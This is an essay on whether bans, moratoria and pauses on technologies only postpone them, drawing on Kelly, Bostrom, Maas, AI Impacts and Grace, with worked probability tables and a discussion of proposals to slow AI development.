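# Do attempts to halt or slow a technology merely delay it?

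## What it means to halt or to delay a technology

Governments, scientists and protesters have tried many times to stop or slow a technology. The postponement argument is the claim that these attempts are pointless because someone will build the technology anyway, only later. Some critics of this argument point to technologies that nobody built although somebody could have. Others accept that a stop may not last but still want one because they have a use for the extra time. The debate is old, and the prospect of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) has revived it.

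Part of the disagreement comes from using terms loosely. A moratorium is a suspension declared temporary, either by law or by agreement among practitioners. A ban is a legal prohibition with no stated end date. Neither term determines how long the stop lasts in practice, since a government can renew a moratorium for decades or repeal a ban within a year. A halt is a stop with no foreseeable end, even if it could in principle be reversed.

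Restraint means not developing or not deploying a technology despite having the means and a reason to pursue it. The definition requires a reason because many inventions disappear for lack of interest, which is no evidence that stopping a technology works. Writers define restraint differently. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defines it as a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, and he accepts almost any motive. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only actors who could have expected substantial value from a technology and gave it up over harms that would not have fallen directly on them. A state that drops a weapon because it costs too much would not qualify. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, also includes actors who merely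 hesitated or proceeded carefully. The number of successes therefore depends a good deal on which definition is used.

### Who acts, and by what means

In a practitioners' moratorium, the scientists or engineers who do the work agree among themselves to suspend it. In a legal ban, a legislature or regulator forbids it. A funder can withdraw the money. By Maas's account, the US military research agency DARPA did this in the early 1990s, when it ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the funds to applied computing. A state that fears a rival's programme can deny it inputs such as materials, machinery or chips. Protesters can occupy or blockade a site to stop work there. Saboteurs can damage property or equipment to stop or slow its use. A state can also destroy another state's facilities in a military strike.

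Occupation, blockade and sabotage are forms of direct action, in which people interfere with the disputed activity themselves instead of asking an authority to act. Some direct action is also civil disobedience, meaning public, non-violent law-breaking, but secret sabotage is not. Nor is all civil disobedience direct action in this sense, since an illegal march may obstruct no work.

The conditions that keep a halt in place depend on the method. A moratorium lasts as long as the people who agreed to it keep their word and nobody else takes up the work. A law needs enforcement and applies only within its jurisdiction. A blockade ends when the protesters leave or the police remove them. After sabotage or a strike, the owner can rebuild, so how long the halt lasts depends on how much money, skill and will the owner has left.

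### The stage at which the stop falls

Research establishes whether and how something could work. Development turns the finding into a working product, deployment puts the product into service or on the market, and use is what people then do with it. Halting one stage may not halt the others.

In July 2019 Oakland, California, became the third US city to bar its own departments from using facial recognition, as Toyama (2019) reports in *Bring on the Technology Bans*. The rule did not forbid anyone to study the technology, improve it or sell it elsewhere. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, one of the examples in *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* (2024), likewise applied in one country and left the American company that built the chatbot free to go on developing it. Iglesias Keller and Appelman, in *An anatomy of digital technology bans*, find that bans on digital technologies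 are rarely complete prohibitions, and that governments also use them to communicate authority and sovereignty. Oakland's rule did not aim to stop facial recognition altogether, so it should not be judged a failure for not doing so.

Halts early in development attract less notice. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, point out that research on responsible AI mostly concerns systems already in service, although decisions made well before release determine which systems reach the public. They treat those decisions as a separate and neglected point for intervention. Military technologies have been stopped at both stages. Maas notes that the physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built, whereas treaties ended American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era that were already running.

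The stage at which a technology is stopped probably affects how long the stop can last. A ban on deployment alone may leave a finished design, customers and a trained workforce in place when the rule lapses, whereas none of these exist yet if work ends at the research stage. Toyama thinks the problem is worst for software, because copying it costs almost nothing. Hacking techniques that the US National Security Agency developed, for example, later turned up in attacks by China, Russia and North Korea. But when a technology is stopped early, nobody yet knows much about its harms, or about the benefits that people would be giving up.

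### Three claims inside "merely delays"

To say that a stop merely delays a technology is to make three claims at once, and any of them can be true while the others are false:

- the technology arrives in the end;
- it arrives in the same form that it would have had anyway;
- nothing useful happens in the interval.

Whether a technology has "arrived" can depend on whether one asks if it exists anywhere or how many states have it. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so in the first sense nobody stopped them. Yet Toyama credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 with keeping them to eight or nine countries, and Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Someone who calls nuclear weapons unstoppable may therefore agree on every fact with someone who calls the treaty a success.

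The claim that a delayed technology arrives in the same form gets too little attention. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, Kevin Kelly surveys historical bans and concludes that prohibitions are postponements, but even he speaks of delaying "a specific version" of a technology. If a different version arrives later, the ban has changed the technology's form as well as its timing. The later version might be safer, or it might be worse, for instance if only the people least troubled by the risks kept working on it.

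While a technology is delayed, people can build around an alternative. Maas reports that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then lost out to petrol cars, which buyers found more masculine and better suited to touring. No one had banned electric cars, but they came back only after people had spent most of a century building cities, refineries and an oil trade around petrol. When the delay comes from a deliberate stop, people may use the time to write laws, find a substitute or, as Toyama hopes, debate which technologies they want at all. But if the technology would have saved lives, people die while they wait.

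The conclusion that suppression is pointless depends on all three claims. An opponent needs to refute only one of them, and then show that the benefits of suppression outweighed its drawbacks.

### Measuring a delay

The delay caused by an intervention is the date a technology arrives minus the date it would have arrived without the intervention. If a machine appears in 2040 and would otherwise have appeared in 2030, the delay is ten years. If another laboratory takes up the banned work without losing any time, the delay is zero. The delay can be negative if the threat of a ban makes developers hurry.

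Analysts can observe when a technology arrived after an intervention, but they can only estimate when it would have arrived without one. To do so, they can extend the earlier trend, study the developers' own plans, or look at a country that had no ban. All these methods have weaknesses. Comparing countries is particularly awkward because researchers who leave the country with the ban may speed up work in the country without it, so its progress no longer shows what would have happened if there had been no ban anywhere.

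Maas argues that observers underestimate restraint in hindsight, because weapons that exist are more conspicuous than those never built, and because people later assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. It is equally easy to overestimate restraint. By his account, nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as worries about risk, so anyone who credits only the worries will overstate their effect.

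Some writers estimate a change in probability instead of a change in date. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the effect of a protest as the probability of an event with the protests minus its probability without them, and gives a range of 5–15% for de-nuclearisation in Kazakhstan in the early 1990s. Such a number is a judgement that nobody can check against a record, but stating it makes explicit the guess about what would have happened without the protests.

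Probability also explains why a halt and a delay differ only in degree. Suppose a technology that has not yet arrived has the same chance *p* of arriving each year. The mean wait is then 1/*p* years, and the chance that it is still absent after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly chance of 20%, the mean wait is 5 years. If a ban cuts the chance to 1%, the mean wait rises to 100 years.

| Yearly chance of arrival | Mean wait | Chance of arrival within 10 years | Chance of absence after 50 years |
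|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 89% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 20 years | 40% | 8% |
| 1% | 100 years | 10% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1% | 95% |

In every row, the probability that the technology has arrived approaches certainty as the years pass. "It will come in the end" is therefore not very informative without a date, since it is compatible with a wait of five years or a thousand. No row marks the point where a delay becomes a halt.

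The waits in the table assume that the ban stays in place. If it instead keeps the yearly chance at 1% for ten years and is then repealed, returning the chance to 20%, the mean wait is about 14 years, a delay of 9. If the government has a 5% chance of repealing the ban each year, the mean wait is about 21 years, compared with 100 under a permanent ban. There may also be an overhang, meaning that progress in the technology's inputs builds up during the ban and allows faster growth afterward. If an overhang raises the yearly chance to 50% after a ten-year ban, the mean wait falls to a little over 11 years. Much of the dispute about halting and delaying is therefore about how long a ban lasts and how much progress continues during it. A constant yearly chance is also a simplification. For many technologies, the chance rises as parts get cheaper and knowledge spreads, so a ban has to become stricter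 each year to have the same effect.

### Futility as a forecast and as a deterrent

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of resistance to political change and identified three stock objections to reform. *Futility* is the objection that a reform will not noticeably reduce the problem, *perversity* that it will make the problem worse, and *jeopardy* that it will endanger something valuable which society has already achieved. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (Sunstein, 2022) gives a current example of each: background checks on gun buyers will do no good, a higher minimum wage will cost the poorest workers their jobs, and a mask mandate will threaten individual freedom. It also mentions the complaint that one nation's cuts in greenhouse gases achieve nothing by themselves, which closely resembles the complaint that one nation's ban on a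 technology only moves the work abroad.

The postponement argument is a mild form of the futility objection, since the people who make it grant that the date changes. The other two objections, perversity and jeopardy, appear in the same disputes. For perversity, Maas describes the fear that careful AI developers who hold back will leave the field to less scrupulous ones. For jeopardy, Sunstein quotes the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who thought it lucky that the crowd gained political power only after the great inventions. Le Bon believed that a democracy of his own day would have made the mechanical loom and the railway impossible, or at least impossible without revolutions.

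These objections are hard to combine. Hirschman (1988) observed in his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* that it is hard to argue both that a change will backfire and that it will have no effect, so different critics usually make the two arguments. Le Bon's worry conflicts with the postponement argument in the same way, because a ban can deprive the world of the railway only if it works. A critic who says that a pause would change nothing and would also forfeit enormous benefits has to explain how both can be true. The critic can answer that the country that pauses loses the benefits while the rest of the world carries on, but this depends on rivals taking up the work.

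Hirschman thought the three objections were most typical of conservatives, but allowed that any group out of power may use them. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, notes that a later chapter of Hirschman's book covers progressive rhetoric, including the claim that it is futile to impede the march of history. Replacing "history" with "technology" in that claim gives very nearly the postponement argument, which may be why the argument appeals to people of quite different politics.

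None of this shows that the argument is wrong. David Gordon's *Tea for One* (Mises Review, 1996), a hostile review of a later book by Hirschman, quotes Hirschman's concession that finding one of these objections in a debate does not refute it. Sunstein concludes that evidence sometimes supports these objections, but that they are often speculation. Judging whether bans on technologies fail requires looking at their record.

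People use the argument to forecast that a given stop will fail, and events can prove them wrong if they name a stage, a place and a date. They also use it to discourage others from trying, and that works as long as the audience believes it. Dunn writes that being told their efforts cannot matter saps people's morale, but gives them far less reason to hold back than being told their efforts will do damage. A campaigner who is told that an effort is futile can always answer that there is no harm in trying. This may explain why opponents of a ban often add that it would help a rival or lead to deaths.

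Still, a discouraging belief can have large effects even if it is false. Maas reports that English inventors and investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The belief that bans always fail could similarly discourage people from proposing one, and if nobody tries a ban, there is no evidence of whether it would have held.

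## The view that bans and pauses only postpone

In 2004, Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and former editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, worked with Michele McGinnis to gather historical cases and see whether bans work. Kelly first published the results in *The Futility of Prohibition* (February 2006, according to the notes in his later book) and repeated them with firmer conclusions in that book, *What Technology Wants* (2010). The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses general reasoning rather than cases to reach a similar view of what people will eventually invent, but he does not conclude that slowing a technology is futile.

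### Kelly's survey

Kelly defines a large-scale prohibition as an official injunction against a specific technology by a culture, a religious group or a nation. He leaves out refusals by individuals and small localities, and inventions that people merely ignored. He found about 40 cases spanning 1,000 years. His examples of widely banned inventions include crossbows, cars, bathtubs, vaccines and the internet.

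A few of these bans lasted for centuries, including Ming China's three-century ban on exploration ships and a two-century Italian ban on silk spinning. Most lasted little longer than an accepted technology takes to become obsolete. Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that more recent bans were shorter. He attributes this to the pace of invention, arguing that bans could last for centuries when technologies did, but now end within a few years because a product may become obsolete that quickly. He concludes that "prohibitions are in effect postponements."

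Kelly argues that banning a technology in one place moves it to another. In 1299, Florence forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals in their accounts, but the rest of Italy eagerly adopted them. Some countries ban genetically modified crops or nuclear power, but when he wrote, the area planted with such crops was growing by 9% a year worldwide and nuclear output by 2%. He also thinks people ban inventions before they understand them. Thomas Edison listed possible uses for his phonograph a year after building it, and added recorded music almost as an afterthought. Early critics of the car worried about exploding engines, but traffic jams and pollution became serious only once hundreds of thousands of cars were on the road.

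Kelly therefore recommends using new technologies early, watching them constantly and finding better uses for the harmful ones. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy asked his fellow scientists to give up work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology that could lead to weapons. Kelly calls such a moratorium "exactly the wrong thing to do", because he considers these technologies inevitable, and proposes a "try-atorium" instead. He writes that people cannot choose whether genetically engineered crops will exist, but they can choose whether the innovations are in public or private hands and whether engineers design for generations or for the next business quarter. On this view, people who put their effort into stopping an inevitable technology fail and also lose the chance to shape it.

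Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, makes the broader claim in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that useful technologies get cheaper and spread unless something unusual prevents it. Kelly likewise thinks new things spread unless a society rejects them. But both claims leave room for successful intervention, and Suleyman himself argues that societies must try to contain the most dangerous technologies, despite the poor precedents.

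### The technological completion conjecture

The most careful general statement of the idea is the technological completion conjecture in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually have "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

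The conjecture applies unless scientific and technological research ends more or less everywhere, so a ban on one line of research gives no exemption from it. Bostrom expects the missing capability to arrive anyway, either by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he says that deliberately stopping research on that scale is hardly realistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation.

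The conjecture is also about capabilities, or what people are able to do, rather than particular devices. If a ban stops one design and people later gain the same ability from another, the conjecture still holds. It sets no date, and Bostrom points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it. A treaty that keeps a finished weapon in storage forever would therefore be consistent with the conjecture.

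Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve even with endless effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. People who believe restraint can last think this second case is possible, so citing the conjecture against them assumes the point in dispute. Bostrom does not claim to have proved the conjecture, and he invites readers who find it broadly plausible to look for exceptions.

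Other people's summaries can leave out Bostrom's qualifications. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, extends the conjecture to every capability that the laws of physics allow. It omits his phrase "important basic", which allowed for trivial or highly specific inventions that nobody ever gets round to developing.

### How a ban could leak

Bostrom's 2019 paper also describes how suppression might fail. He imagines that a nuclear bomb had turned out to be easy to make from common materials, and that the physicist Leo Szilard had realised this in 1933. Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few of them will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the dangerous idea.

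Suppose he persuades the American president to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities close their departments. The dismissed physicists wonder what the secret is, some of them work it out, and some of those tell their friends. An opponent of the ban might publish the idea in protest. Employees reveal details by accident, and spies take the secret abroad. Even if none of this happened, scientists in other countries would make the discovery independently, as scientists often do.

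The story is fiction, but each step is believable, and together they show why a single failure is enough to end a ban's effect on knowledge. Bostrom notes a milder, real example in which several US government agencies tried and failed to block the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

But the story depends heavily on the bomb being easy to make. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. That difficulty, along with treaties and other efforts against proliferation, helps explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. A government can restrict rare materials and large factories much more easily than an idea anyone can carry out with household items. The postponement argument is therefore strongest for technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to copy, and writers who apply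 it equally to all technologies are overreaching.

### The argument in steps

Neither Kelly nor Bostrom sets the argument out formally, but something like the following lies behind both of their views.

1. The technology is possible.
2. It is valuable to someone.
3. Several parties can build it.
4. No ban binds all of them for ever.
5. So it arrives.

Different historical cases test different premises:

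| Premise | What would make it false | Cases that test it |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is possible | It is physically impossible, or stays too difficult to build | Projects that engineers dropped before anyone knew whether they would work |
| It is valuable to someone | Demand disappears, or a substitute does the job as well | Weapons that states abandoned, and products that stayed unpopular or lost out to substitutes after a ban |
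| Several parties can build it | Only one party has the skill, money or materials | Rivals who did or did not take up abandoned work, strikes on nuclear programmes, and occupations or machine-breaking at a single site |
| No ban binds all of them for ever | Every capable party stays bound by a law, a treaty or a shared norm | Scientists' moratoria, national bans and weapons treaties |

Taken literally, the premise that no ban lasts for ever is almost certainly true, since no human institution has. But it is very weak without a date, because someone who wants to keep a technology away for fifty years can accept it.

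The four premises also do not quite guarantee that the technology arrives, because a party that is free to build something may never do so. A constant yearly chance of arrival, as in the earlier table, makes arrival certain in the long run, but if the chance shrinks quickly enough, arrival never becomes certain. Suppose the chance starts at 5% a year and falls by a tenth of its value every year, perhaps because the specialists retire and industry settles on a substitute. The chances for all future years then add up to only about 0.5, and the probability that the technology never arrives is about 60%.

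Bostrom expects the opposite, because progress elsewhere keeps making the neglected technology easier to build. If the chance of arrival is a constant 0.1% a year, it takes nearly 700 years for the technology to become more likely than not to have arrived. If the chance starts at 0.1% but grows by 10% a year, it takes about 45. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on whether the technology gets easier to build faster than the obstacles grow, which the general argument can't establish for any particular technology.

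The argument that suppressing a technology is pointless because it will arrive anyway also assumes that nothing useful happens during the delay. Kelly allows exceptions to this. He grants that the Amish find a delay useful enough, and that others may hope a better replacement will appear in the meantime, but he rejects using a ban to eliminate something altogether.

### What Kelly's chart can show

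Kelly acknowledges that his chart includes only prohibitions that have ended, which undermines the trend he finds. A survey made in 2010 could include a ban that ran from 1990 to 2000, but not one that began in 1990 and was still in force. Recent bans can therefore appear on the chart only if they were short, while a ban from 1510 has had plenty of time to end, even if it was long.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that nothing about bans ever changed. In every century they have the same exponential distribution of lifetimes, which means that a ban is equally likely to end in any year however old it is, and the mean lifetime is 100 years. Among bans that began *a* years before the survey, those that have already ended have an average length of *m* − *a*/(e^(*a*/*m*) − 1), where *m* is the true mean. A survey of ended bans in 2010 would then find this:

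| Year the bans began | Share that had ended by 2010 | Average length of those that had ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1510 | 99% | 97 years |
| 1810 | 86% | 69 years |
| 1910 | 63% | 42 years |
| 1960 | 39% | 23 years |
| 1990 | 18% | 10 years |

The averages fall by about 90%, although a ban that begins in 1990 lasts as long, on average, as one that begins in 1510. Moving the survey date back to 2004, when Kelly and McGinnis did their research, makes the most recent bans look even shorter. The mean of 100 years is assumed for the example, but any fixed mean would produce a similar apparent shortening.

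The standard remedy is to include unfinished bans and count the time they have already run. If 100 of the imaginary bans began in 1990, about 18 would have ended by 2010, after roughly 10 years each, and the other 82 would have run for 20 years. That makes about 1,800 years of prohibition and 18 endings, or 100 years per ending, which is the true mean. Anyone with Kelly's full list could do the same calculation. Some of the missing bans might be long. The Amish have kept their rule against owning cars through a century of debate, and a religious group's rule counts under Kelly's definition, but the chart excludes bans that are still in force.

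Bans may have become shorter, but the chart would slope downward either way, so it is very poor evidence. Bans from before about 1700 would make a better test, since nearly all of them have had time to end. The few that Kelly describes show no obvious trend. By his account, the Church's ban on crossbows began in 1139 and lasted 50 years, and the scribes' guild kept printing out of Paris for 20. He also describes a Chinese ban on ships and a Japanese ban on guns, which both began later than the crossbow ban and lasted longer. These lengths are not very reliable, since Kelly gives the length of the Japanese ban as one century in the post and three in the book. Old records may also overrepresent long bans, because historians can easily miss a two-year ban from the 1300s.

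Even a complete list would not show how long prohibitions delayed a technology, because Kelly measures only how long they stayed in force. The crossbow was prohibited for 50 years, but the delay was about zero. Kelly quotes the historian David Bachrach, who judged the bans "not at all effective", as the crossbow remained the dominant hand-held missile weapon. Kelly admits that whether bans work while they are in force is a much harder question, and his chart does not address it.

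The end of a ban is not always a defeat for its supporters, either. If a government bans a product for 15 years and a newer one makes it obsolete after 12, people in that country have gone without it for its whole useful life. The ban then lapses because nobody cares any more, but on the chart it looks just like a ban that the government dropped because of overwhelming demand. Kelly's observation that most bans last about as long as the technology would have stayed current is compatible with both explanations. To tell them apart, one would need to know why each ban ended.

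Finally, any survey of such attempts depends on what people wrote down. Bostrom judges most known attempts by scientists to censor themselves half-hearted and ineffectual, but adds that a truly successful attempt to suppress scientific information might not appear in the public record.

### What survives of his case

Kelly's other points do not depend on the chart. Large-scale bans do seem to be rare. Even if he overlooked half of them, 80 in a thousand years would not be many. But their rarity shows only that societies seldom impose them, not that they fail. To judge how often they fail, one would need to know how many succeeded, and Kelly gives only the number of attempts.

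He is more convincing when he says that bans are usually local. The authorities he names are a city, a guild, a church and various national governments, none of which ruled everyone who could have used the technology. Arabic numerals, unsurprisingly, flourished outside Florence. The figures for genetically modified crops and nuclear power likewise show that both grew elsewhere despite bans in some countries. But growth might have been faster without the bans, so the figures do not show that the bans had no effect on the total.

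Kelly also mentions cases that are awkward for his view. He writes that the reduction of nuclear stockpiles, from 65,000 weapons in 1986 to about 20,000 when he wrote, is the only worldwide relinquishment that "seems to be working". He adds, though, that the number of countries able to build a weapon was rising. Later he reports Joy's appeal to give up dangerous research, just as the world had given up biological weapons. He neither disputes that example nor explains why it doesn't count as another relinquishment.

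The United States banned the insecticide DDT in 1972, and other countries followed. Kelly blames the loss of household spraying for the return of malaria to deadly levels in Asia and Africa, and complains that aid agencies later refused to pay for spraying programmes. Other causes may also have contributed. But if he is right, the ban had enormous consequences for years, which is hard to reconcile with his general claim that bans do not work. His objection is that the ban stopped a use of DDT that he thinks governments should have kept.

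Kelly's examples still support an important claim, though a narrower one than the claim in his title. If one country bans something that others want and are able to make, the ban will probably not keep it out of the world. Advocates of a national ban therefore have good reason to ask who else could do the work. The examples provide much less evidence about bans that all the capable parties accept, because they include so few of them.

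### The same premise with different advice

Bostrom thinks that most important capabilities will arrive eventually, and he calls the general relinquishment of technology "exceedingly unpromising". He nonetheless differs from Kelly on moratoria and recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He says this makes sense even if people will eventually develop every technology they can. The timing and order of arrival may still matter. He would discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium, for instance, since slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly compensate for making bombs easier to build.

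He also replies to developers who say that somebody else will do the work anyway. If their efforts made no difference to when the invention appeared, they should stop simply because the work would waste time and money. If their efforts do make a difference, stopping delays the invention at least slightly, and a month's delay could be worth having if the technology creates a significant risk every month until defences are ready. This answers the claim that the work is both useful and certain not to affect the timing, but it does not address every motive for continuing. A company may want the profit from being first even if the world gets the invention on the same day.

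Bostrom and Kelly disagree mostly about whether societies can learn from their mistakes with a technology. Kelly wants societies to try technologies out because he thinks only trial reliably reveals their harms, which people can then correct. This approach is sensible for something like the car, whose harms built up over decades. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can learn from trying out a technology of that kind.

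Kelly could answer that nobody can recognise a black ball in advance, and that people who try will mostly stop harmless or beneficial inventions. His examples of failed predictions offer some support for this. Bostrom accepts that slowing dangerous technologies makes no sense if every ball comes as a complete surprise, but he thinks there are sometimes clues. For example, he considers the danger of work on biological weapons obvious enough beforehand. He also admits that delay does not solve a problem that persists for a long time, as when a defence is far harder to develop than the weapon, or when the attacker keeps the advantage however far technology advances.

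## The view that technologies can be left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, is among those who think that people can decline to build a technology and have done so more often than most histories suggest. While Kevin Kelly started from bans and looked at how they ended, Maas started from inventions that somebody had proposed or could have made, and looked at why they arrived late or never. His essay for Verfassungsblog names more than twenty such inventions, and he keeps a working list of about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much further analysis.

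### Maas's catalogue

Maas sorts his cases by cause. Treaty commitments and worries about risk led the United States to pass over nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences. Political infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles. Maas says government policy restricted firearms in Japan for 250 years. He attributes other cases to cost or, as with the electric car, to culture.

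Some of the abandoned projects were strange. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The United States also dropped Project Westford, which relied on half a billion copper needles in orbit to secure US radio communications. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early version of the internet. In France, according to Maas, conflicts of interest among the state elite ended work on the hovertrain, which rides on a cushion of air.

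Only some of the cases in the catalogue involve deliberate restraint. The flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. Apparently nobody had noticed the opportunity earlier, and nobody had held the device back. Maas also suggests that early funding for symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks by decades. Such cases count against the idea that a useful invention arrives as soon as it becomes possible, but they don't show that anyone can deliberately hold one back.

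Maas makes a more modest claim about deliberate restraint. He finds that in a few cases, people seem to have stopped because of genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. These cases are enough for his purpose because they show that technologies can go unbuilt for reasons other than technical failure, which gives lawyers and governments a basis for trying to restrain a technology.

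### Why unbuilt technologies are easy to forget

Maas worries about hindsight partly because of what gets recorded. Failures of arms control are memorable, but a proposal that officials turned down may survive only as a footnote or leave no public record. Maas adds that people today have no reason to suspect that some technologies were ever seriously considered.

People can also misread the cases that do have records. Suppose a government drops a missile design because the fallout would land on its allies. The engineers leave a dozen problems unsolved, as in any project stopped halfway. Decades later, a historian sees those problems in the file and concludes that the missile would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it had. Maas thinks this kind of mistake is common when a state gave up a weapon over risk, cost or moral concern.

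For these reasons, he says his survey may undercount the cases. He is probably right, but finding more cases wouldn't show how promising the technologies were. Most ideas for new machines are bad, so a complete archive of rejected proposals would include many that deserved rejection, as well as forgotten bans that failed.

### Three technologies with large benefits

AI Impacts, a research group, tries to exclude bad ideas from the start, because its Resisted Technological Temptations Project accepts only technologies that promised somebody substantial value. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates:

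| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, accidents, and local opposition that grew into national movements |
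| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get more blame for harm than credit for benefits |

Korzekwa discusses all three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the current version of his essay. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. He thinks such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had already won approval through conventional trials. He puts the loss at "many thousands of lives" and billions or trillions of dollars, a much looser estimate than the one in the table.

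Two of the three technologies are in use. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, according to AI Impacts' 2023 study of nuclear power. Geoengineering remains close to unbuilt, though a start-up released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*.

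Korzekwa concludes that people can resist large incentives when a strong social norm supports an enforceable rule. Besides risking a fine, a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. It also helps that regulators don't share in the gains. They take the blame if they approve something harmful but lose little by blocking something good. Scientists have the most influence while a field is small and a few prestigious people can decide what is respectable to study.

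Korzekwa is most unsure about who could have captured the value. AI Impacts' study of geoengineering, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), estimates the benefit to the world at trillions of dollars a year, but the net benefit to a large country at only about $10 billion a year. The net benefit to an oil company was marginal. Pfizer and Moderna might likewise have earned little extra from selling their vaccines two months earlier. Korzekwa can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion, so they may be much weaker evidence of restraint than the total benefits suggest.

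### Inevitability as an assumption

Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, thinks people tend to assume that technologies are inevitable without checking. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she points out that the world pursues very few of the technologies it could. Most would be worthless, but she lists valuable ones that safety or ethical concerns appear to have slowed drastically. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

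Economic pressure can be weak even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial illnesses were killing roughly 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

Grace suspects that people treat any force greater than zero as unlimited, so they count a stop that can't last for ever as lasting no time, and call a regulation worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. She concedes that this may be unfair. But her examples undermine the claim that large incentives work quickly. They are weaker evidence that a technology can stay unbuilt, since penicillin arrived and the ban on strep A trials ended. Grace herself writes that people probably can't avoid artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) for ever.

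She also questions whether everyone able to build a dangerous technology would want to. She imagines two players who each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and in an ordinary arms race a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that any building at all leads to a disaster that costs both players ten units. If both hold back, each gets zero. The other payoffs to a player are:

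| Chance of disaster | Builds alone | Both build | Holds back while the other builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the other does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Hold back |

With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those values, either mutual restraint or a race can be stable, depending on which one the players expect.

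Grace stresses that the numbers are made up and that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000 units, any chance of it above about 0.9% would deter a player whose rival was holding back. The 90% threshold would not change, because a player whose rival is building faces the disaster either way. The outcome also depends heavily on what the players believe, since a player who thinks the risk is negligible will build.

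Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who want a ban on developing superintelligent AI, think the main obstacle to one is that people do not understand the threat. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that governments impede useful things all the time. American regulators restrict new drugs, housing, childcare and pest control, and every state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. Soares and Yudkowsky think much of this regulation does harm, and that the Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by keeping out dangerous ones.

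Their examples show that governments can make an activity slower and more expensive, even when the public loses a great deal as a result. But most of the industries they list, such as hairdressing in America, still operate under licence, whereas leaving a technology unbuilt requires that nobody builds it anywhere. Their uranium example is closer to what they need, because private companies may not enrich it without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be. They also argue that a ban on AI development could be narrow. People could keep today's chatbots, and most would hardly notice the restrictions, so fewer would have a reason to resist.

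### What the abandoned technologies were worth

Maas does not say in how many of his cases people abandoned the technology because it was useless or too expensive, though he grants that in some the decision-makers thought it unworkable, too costly or redundant. The electric car of the 1900s is also a doubtful example, since its heavy batteries and short range would explain much of its decline without any reference to ideas about masculinity.

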